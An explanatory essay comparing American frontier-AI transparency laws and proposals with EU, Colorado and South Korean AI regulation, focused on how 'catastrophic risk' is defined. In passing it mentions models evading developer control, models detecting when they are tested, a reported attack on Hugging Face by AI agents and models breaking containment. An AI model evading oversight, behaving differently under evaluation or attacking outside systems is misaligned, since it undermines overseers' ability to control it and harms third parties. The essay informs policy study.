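# Frontier AI transparency frameworks aimed at catastrophic risk: how they are designed and how they differ from general AI regulation

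## What these frameworks are and how they came about

A frontier AI transparency framework is a set of rules, proposed or enacted, that requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess and reduce the risk of a few very large harms. These harms are on the scale of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that kills dozens of people. The rules mostly specify what a company must publish, and they do not cover most uses of AI. Three American states have enacted such rules since 2025, and a federal bill is before Congress.

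California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the online archive of AI laws AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, is an example of these rules in practice. Before a company with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new model of the largest size, it must have a safety framework on its website that describes how it tests models for catastrophic risk, responds to the results and uses outside assessors. By the day of release, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of the risk assessments for that model. If someone later steals a copy of the model and a person is hurt as a result, the company must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The company may not make materially false statements about how it handles catastrophic risk. The statute does not require an official to approve the model,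 and it does not set a level of danger at which the company must withhold it.

### The basic concepts

These laws concern foundation models. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition covers a model that can write code, translate a contract and answer chemistry questions, but not a spam filter, which does only one job.

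Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Because the level of capability this implies keeps changing, legislators use training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In most American texts the threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The proxy has some basis, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent improvements in AI largely, though not exclusively, to increased scale.

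Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model, so the laws treat theft of the weights as a safety matter as well as a commercial loss.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific thing, in this context usually something dangerous. The developer reports the results in a system card (or model card), a document released with the model. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2025 example of how evaluations, system cards and a developer's policy fit together at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's policy called for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote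 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might need those safeguards. In May, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had added safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

AI developers adopted these frameworks without any law requiring them to. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) it listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, developers also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which emphasize public transparency.

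Disclosure was still uneven. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers. The average score was 34 percent for transparency about training data, 31 percent for risk mitigations and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. They also describe evaluation techniques as nascent and ad hoc, and point to evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. A law that makes companies publish their evaluation results therefore gives the public the best available measurements, though these may still be poor.

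### SB 1047, the veto and the California Report

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. It passed the legislature in August 2024. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), the bill aimed to stop models above a certain level of compute from being used to produce "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, by imposing a form of liability on developers. According to the bill digest at CalMatters, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut a covered model down completely and implement a written safety and security protocol before starting to train it. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for any further violation. The bill would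 also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on the companies that supply the computing power. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, set out in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not dispute the risk, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence.

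On the day of the veto, the governor announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, led what became the California Report. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, and took no position on any particular bill.

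Bommasani and colleagues start from what an earlier international scientific report called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for firm evidence may act too late. They suggest easing the dilemma with policies that produce evidence. Companies know far more about their own models than anyone else does, and they think history gives reason to worry about such a gap. In one of their examples, ExxonMobil researchers modeled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company's public statements treated climate projections as uncertain or speculative. (Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.) Mandatory disclosure would narrow the gap. It would help the public, and it would also help the government when it buys AI systems, writes rules,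 and decides where to spend a limited enforcement budget.

The report calls its approach "trust but verify". It treats transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient without some way of checking what is disclosed. It therefore also recommends third-party evaluation, legal protection for those evaluators and for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms after release. A legislature that adopted only the disclosure duties would be following only part of the advice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) said that perhaps the most surprising aspect of the report was how close its principles came to the final version of the vetoed bill, which Li had lobbied against.

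### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

On 7 July 2025, about three weeks after the final report, Anthropic published a two-page outline for a law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The company meant it for state, federal or international use. It is short enough to describe in full, and the later statutes share most of its parts.

The outline applies only to companies developing frontier models, which it identifies by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending, without giving figures. In the accompanying post, Anthropic offered examples it had discussed internally: annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. Start-ups and very small companies would be exempt.

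The central duty is to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, before deploying a model. The framework has to deal with two kinds of catastrophic risk. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the other is significant harm from a model that acts autonomously against the intent of its developers and users. Anthropic sets seven minimum requirements for the framework and its upkeep:

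- The company identifies the models to which the framework applies.
- It describes how it plans to assess and mitigate the risks.
- It explains how it may modify the framework later.
- It names a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance.
- It describes how employees can raise concerns, and what protects them from retaliation.
- It confirms separately, before deployment, that it has put the framework into practice.
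- It keeps copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years.

The list includes no standard that the answers must meet. A company has to describe its evaluations and mitigations, but it decides for itself how demanding they are. The outline refers to "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. That word could matter in court, but the outline doesn't define it.

The company then posts the framework on its website and publicly certifies that it is complying with it. Whenever it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, it also publishes a system card that summarizes its tests, their results and the mitigations that the framework required. It may redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model, but it must briefly identify each omission and justify it.

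The outline's three lines on enforcement would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, let an attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations, and give the company 30 days to correct a violation (a "right to cure"). Anthropic said it emphasized false statements because making them illegal would extend existing whistleblower protections to employees who expose them. The outline does not require companies to report incidents, undergo outside audits or report to government on models they use only internally. SB 53 later required companies to report incidents and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. An Illinois act signed in July 2026, but not yet in force, requires both of those and an outside audit.

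Anthropic already made these disclosures voluntarily, but it wanted the law to require them because companies could otherwise stop making them as models became more powerful. It said a law would also standardize industry practices without "setting them in stone". Anthropic argued against stricter rules, saying that evaluation methods become outdated within months, so a test fixed by government would soon be the wrong one. It conceded that views differ on whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and it presented disclosure as a way to gather evidence on whether further regulation was needed.

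The reasoning holds for publication, but a duty to publish a safety framework does not stop a company from weakening the commitments in it, because the company may modify them. The proposal was also convenient for Anthropic, which wrote it. By the company's account, the leading laboratories had already implemented similar approaches, so the law would have required little new of them. This is not an argument against the rules, but it suggests that they closely followed existing practice.

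### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener had returned in early 2025 with SB 53, at first largely a whistleblower protection bill. In July, after the California Report was finished, he rewrote it around published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. The biggest difference from SB 1047, as MultiState noted, was that developers would face penalties for failing in their reporting duties but no new liability for the harms their models cause. Wiener summed this up on social media as "No liability." The July draft had no revenue test and set its casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted text applies the heavier duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million and lowers the threshold to more than 50. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

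The act clearly draws on the California Report, since one of the legislature's findings in AGORA's copy of the act repeats the report's fourth principle word for word. Anthropic's influence is harder to establish. Its outline and the statute have much the same structure, but both drew on the laboratories' voluntary practices, and a similar bill, the RAISE Act, was already awaiting the New York governor's decision when Wiener made his amendments.

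Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because the new law still selects models by training compute. The legislature acknowledged this problem, finding that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The law's lighter burden seems more likely to explain why the governor changed his mind, since covering some of the wrong models does less damage when their developers face paperwork rather than liability.

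New York and Illinois followed. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025) and signed its final version the following March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York has since opened a registration portal for developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as largely modeled on the two earlier laws, but with a new duty to retain independent auditors. That duty and the duty to publish a safety framework start a year after the rest of the act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Another law firm,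 Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with four colleagues, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's content is now unsettled because Trahan released an outline on 19 November that changes how it would treat state laws. She had not published a full text reflecting the outline ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI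 Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Of the four texts, only SB 53 is in force, according to The Paypers' comparison of the state laws, *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Dates | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | The Paypers |
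| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; most duties begin on 1 January 2027, the safety framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | Wilson Sonsini; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced, not passed | Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026; Trahan's outline of a revision dates from 19 November 2026 | Broadband Breakfast; Lau and colleagues |

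## Which harms count as catastrophic

Most of the duties in SB 53, from the safety framework to the ban on false statements, depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", so that definition determines which AI harms the law covers. Later texts have borrowed it with seemingly minor changes, some of which are significant.

### The definition in SB 53

In AGORA's copy of the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on a certain scale. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if damaged and lost property adds up to more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

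- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under the "foreseeable and material" test, a developer has to consider harms that have never happened. The act gives no probability above which a risk becomes material. The developer is the first to judge whether a risk is material, when it writes its safety framework.

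A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being the only cause, or even the main one. A person who releases a pathogen is responsible for the deaths, but the model still materially contributes if its help made a real difference. One of the act's exclusions applies the same idea to software. If a frontier model works in combination with other programs and does not materially contribute to the harm, the risk falls outside the definition.

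Meeting either the casualty figure or the damage figure is enough, and serious injuries count the same as deaths. Summaries often omit this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, refers to risks that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. The act does not define "serious injury", "single incident" or "cyberattack", so a court may have to decide what they mean.

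The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover a lawful federal military operation that uses a frontier model, however many people die. Another exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore does not have to treat its model's ability to recite a textbook as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, because that also runs on a foundation model. It is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from scattered papers, puts them in order and helps the user when a step fails, because each fact may be public even though no public source resembles the whole.

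The Department of Technology's yearly review of the act's definitions does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower chapter has a second version of this definition, which refers to any foundation model instead of only frontier models. The law therefore also protects safety staff at a frontier developer who report a danger from one of its smaller models.

### Five cases

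Five invented cases show how the elements work together. In each, the developer's frontier model contributed to harm that the developer could have foreseen.

A model might help someone make and release a pathogen that injures 60 people. The pathogen is a biological weapon, and the number is high enough if the injuries are serious. The risk is then catastrophic if the model gave expert-level guidance that the person could not have found in similar form elsewhere, but not if it repeated a published protocol. If ten of the 60 people have only mild symptoms, the remaining 50 serious injuries are too few, because the act requires more than 50.

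A cyberattack that causes $1.2 billion in losses also counts if a model carries it out without human oversight. The same attack would not fit the clause if a criminal had directed the model throughout. The type of loss could also matter. If $300 million of it is lost sales, a developer could argue that only $900 million is damage to property.

A biased recruitment model that affects 100,000 applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because discrimination is not on the law's list of events. This is true regardless of how many applicants are affected or how much they lose in wages. Other laws deal with discrimination in hiring, and SB 53 leaves them in place.

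If 80 people died by suicide over two years after long conversations with the same chatbot, the deaths would exceed the threshold, and a court might well find that the model contributed. The case would still fail because 80 separate deaths are hard to describe as a single incident. Even if they counted as one, encouraging suicide is not among the crimes the act names.

If share prices fall by $2 billion after a model causes a failure, that loss does not count toward the threshold, because lost equity value is excluded. This is true even when the failure is a listed event, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. If the attack also destroyed $200 million worth of data, only the $200 million would count.

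### How other texts draw the line

The enacted version of SB 53 lowers the casualty figure to 50, from 100 in the July 2025 draft and an earlier draft in New York, but it covers a considerably narrower list of events. The July list, reproduced in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and the enacted text drops the word "assist". The July list also covered serious or violent felonies in general, committed with "limited" human intervention, which the enacted text changes to "no meaningful" human intervention. The draft allowed the harm to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text keeps only the single incident.

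As a result, the July draft covers a gang's use of a model to break into hospitals if more than 100 people come to serious harm, but the act's cyberattack clause does not cover it at all. This gap is significant because such misuse is already happening. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

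The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's numerical thresholds, single-incident requirement and exclusions, but adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If Congress passed the bill, it would close a gap in California's law, because help with building a cyber weapon would count even if a person then used the weapon. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Help below expert level could then qualify, but the new wording may also narrow the clause, because a developer could argue that help is publicly available if every rival's chatbot offers it. Like California's, the bill's exclusion for public information doesn't count foundation models as a public source, but the weapons clause has no such qualifier.

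Anthropic has changed its list since its 2025 outline. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 recommends a definition in line with SB 53 and gives priority to four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer on the priority list. Automated research harms nobody by itself, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company included it because AI systems are automating the development of AI, which could amplify the other three risks. Under this proposal, a developer would have to test for an ability that SB 53 covers only through the harms it might lead to.

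A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to congressional offices in autumn 2026 has an even shorter list. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Text | Status | Scale of harm | Kinds of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | Proposal | No figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; autonomous models acting against their developers' and users' intent | Anthropic |
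| SB 53, July 2025 version | Superseded draft | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | The same weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| SB 53 as signed | In force | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | The same weapons; cyberattacks and four named crimes with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | AGORA |
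| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Proposal | In line with SB 53 | Priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research | Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Introduced, not passed | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private draft | More than 50, or more than $1 billion, and imminent | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | CNA |

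### Why the laws single out these harms

Anthropic says that it chose its four categories because the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse, and something that frontier models could plausibly enable soon. Irreversibility affects what kind of law is suitable. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, a court can order the employer to compensate the applicant and change the software. After an epidemic, compensation comes too late, and the developer may not have enough money to pay it. Some of the company's critics agree that irreversibility matters. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected a comparison between frontier AI and ordinary workplace hazards because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, including a permanent loss of control over the future. The argument is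 more convincing for harms of that size than for those near the legal threshold, such as a cyberattack that costs $1.1 billion, which are not obviously irreversible.

Another reason is that developers have information nobody else has. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature finds that companies research the effects of their own technology and that not all of them report consistently. Outsiders can look for hiring bias by comparing applicants with the people hired, although they often need the employer's records. They cannot test whether an unreleased model could help with a pathogen, because only the developer has the model. It seems right to require disclosure from the party that sees the danger first. However, this reasoning does not clearly distinguish the listed harms from the others. A chatbot company also holds the conversations that would show how often its users talk about suicide,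 so the same argument would support requiring it to publish that information.

There is also a political reason to focus on catastrophic harms. People who disagree about bias, copyright or what chatbots should say to children can still agree that a model should not help to build a biological weapon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support for SB 53 from civil society, labor and AI safety groups and from Anthropic, and its members had passed an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both the large developers and the safety advocates support.

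Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the committee's analysis, the narrower definitions and the new exemptions were among the changes made after the committee's vote "to address opposition concerns". At least some of the definition's narrowness therefore came from bargaining, so not every word of it reflects a principle.

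Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope of their 2026 scientific report, but for a different reason. They limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They wanted to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel, and thought rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high. Their report still covers scams, job losses and threats to human autonomy, so a focus on the frontier does not by itself lead to a list as short as California's.

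### Present and cumulative harms

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as concerned with catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Some critics of the AI industry would reverse these priorities. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in August 2023, before any of these laws existed, that the real threat from AI is what it already does. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They regarded AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" as hype from AI firms. In the Deccan Herald's copy of the article, they urged policymakers to rely on research into the people the technology hurts now.

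Part of this objection does not apply to SB 53. The act does not depend on a belief that AI could cause human extinction, since 51 serious injuries are enough to count as catastrophic. It also takes nothing away from the people Bender and Hanna have in mind, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. The objection could still be right that a legislature that has passed an AI safety law may feel that it has dealt with AI. That depends on how politicians behave, so it cannot be settled from the text of the act.

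A stronger objection to the definition is that it leaves out most cumulative harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that Anthropic's draft bill leaves out AI-powered fraud. SB 53 does list theft by false pretense, but only counts it if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses. Nearly all ordinary fraud falls outside this definition because it has a human organizer and thousands of victims who each lose a modest sum.

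A defender can reply that a law that added up small harms would soon cover every product with many users and would no longer be about catastrophes. That objection is fair, but the July draft offered a middle way. Its phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have allowed the losses from one fraudulent operation to count together without adding up unrelated events. The phrase probably would not have covered the chatbot suicides, but it would have given a lawyer a stronger basis for arguing that it did.

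Another criticism is that the threshold is too high. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not qualify for federal intervention under Anthropic's draft. Mother Jones makes the same complaint about a model that might kill only a few people. Mowshowitz cites a real example, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so he argues that the threshold would not have triggered any response.

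Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that the company took the threshold directly from California law, and that the threshold does not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. He added that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His point about other tools seems to conflict with CNA's account of the draft, in which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model and no other federal body could suspend one.

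In SB 53, the borrowed number mostly determines what a developer must assess and write about. A developer that tests whether its model can break into computer networks cannot know in advance whether the damage would stop at $900 million, so it has to run the same tests wherever the threshold is set. In Anthropic's draft, the number determines whether the government may act against a particular model, so a case just below the threshold has a quite different outcome from one just above it. A figure that is tolerable for deciding what developers must assess may be much too high for deciding when the government may act.

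### Disputed probabilities

Some opponents doubt that the listed events are likely enough to justify a law. According to a July 2025 summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argue that the evidence is still too limited and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. The record so far partly supports them. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts dated 5 November 2026, observes that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories have caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

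The committee answered with the evidence dilemma, as the California Report had done. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the risks they study are already causing documented harm, while others are less certain but could be severe. A clean record is also weak evidence that rare events won't happen, particularly when each year's models can do things the previous year's could not. Anthropic replied in 2025 that disclosure would itself supply the missing evidence. That argument works reasonably well for SB 53, because the law doesn't require anyone to agree on a number for the risk first. A company that thinks the danger is remote can say so in its safety framework, as long as it explains how it reached that view.

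The FRONTIER Act would need a more numerical estimate of risk. It defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is easy to apply to small catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $100,000, and the benefits of almost any commercial model would exceed that. If the same odds apply to an event that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and an error of a factor of ten in the odds would make it 10 or 1,000. The independent assessors who apply the test would have to choose among such figures without enough evidence at present to know which is right.

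## How the approach differs from laws on AI in general

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the harm that AI does, which other laws have to address. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* sorts American state laws on AI into three groups. California, New York and Illinois regulate the few companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Other laws target particular products and abuses, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado regulates important decisions about people, such as those in hiring and lending, whether or not the software involved is a frontier model.

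A frontier law applies when a company has trained a very large model, even if nobody uses the model for anything sensitive. Colorado's law applies when a business puts software, however small and simple, to a sensitive use. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of this difference. The European Union and South Korea each regulate both uses and large models in a single act.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

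The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses are legal but subject to detailed duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, have no special duties.

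A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk on its own if its purpose falls within a field the Act lists. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, and keep technical documentation. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must have it assessed against these requirements, and for most stand-alone systems it may do the assessment itself.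 A business that uses the system, the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform the people it makes decisions about.

These duties set a standard for the system itself, so a provider that honestly documented a hiring tool could still break the law if it trained the tool on badly unrepresentative data. Under SB 53, a developer that honestly describes a weak testing method has met its duty to describe it.

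The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act also has a grace clause for systems that are on the market before the duties begin, which come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool launched in autumn 2027 for years without the high-risk rules ever applying to it. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline.)

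The omnibus tightened other parts of the Act. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two new bans in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The omnibus also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

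### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run a risk-management program and assess their systems' impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law drops all of these duties. Older comparisons with SB 53, such as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), describe the repealed act.

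The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that a business uses to help make a decision about someone's education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

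The developer of such a tool must tell its business customers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations and how to review its output. The customer, as deployer, must notify people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the tool's answer, but the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

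Colorado's law has also become mainly a disclosure law since the state dropped the duty of care. It still differs from SB 53 in who receives the information. A California developer informs the public and a state office about a danger that may never materialize, while a Colorado employer informs a particular person who has just lost an opportunity and may want to contest the decision. That person may also have a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable for discrimination under that law, with fault divided according to how much each contributed.

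Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, usually after giving the business 60 days to correct a violation. It is unclear when enforcement will begin. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the court's order in that case also covers the replacement. According to Jones Walker, the attorney general will not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after the ruling. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state adopted its final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to make that request. Businesses must comply from 1 January, but the attorney general may never penalize violations from the first weeks.

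### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's framework act, often called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its central category is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, medical devices, hiring and loan screening. A company that offers such a system must plan for its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and have people supervise it. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label its output.

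The Korean act also includes a short frontier provision. If a system's training compute reaches a threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 operations, its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to accidents. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure. Enforcement is mild, however. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

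### The EU's rules for the largest models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which is Europe's closest equivalent to SB 53. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most developers of general-purpose models must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties.

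Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. SB 53's threshold is fixed, so neither the company nor the state can argue that a particular model should be an exception.

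The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. Its definition covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model. It sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require a single incident, so many smaller harms can together count as a systemic risk.

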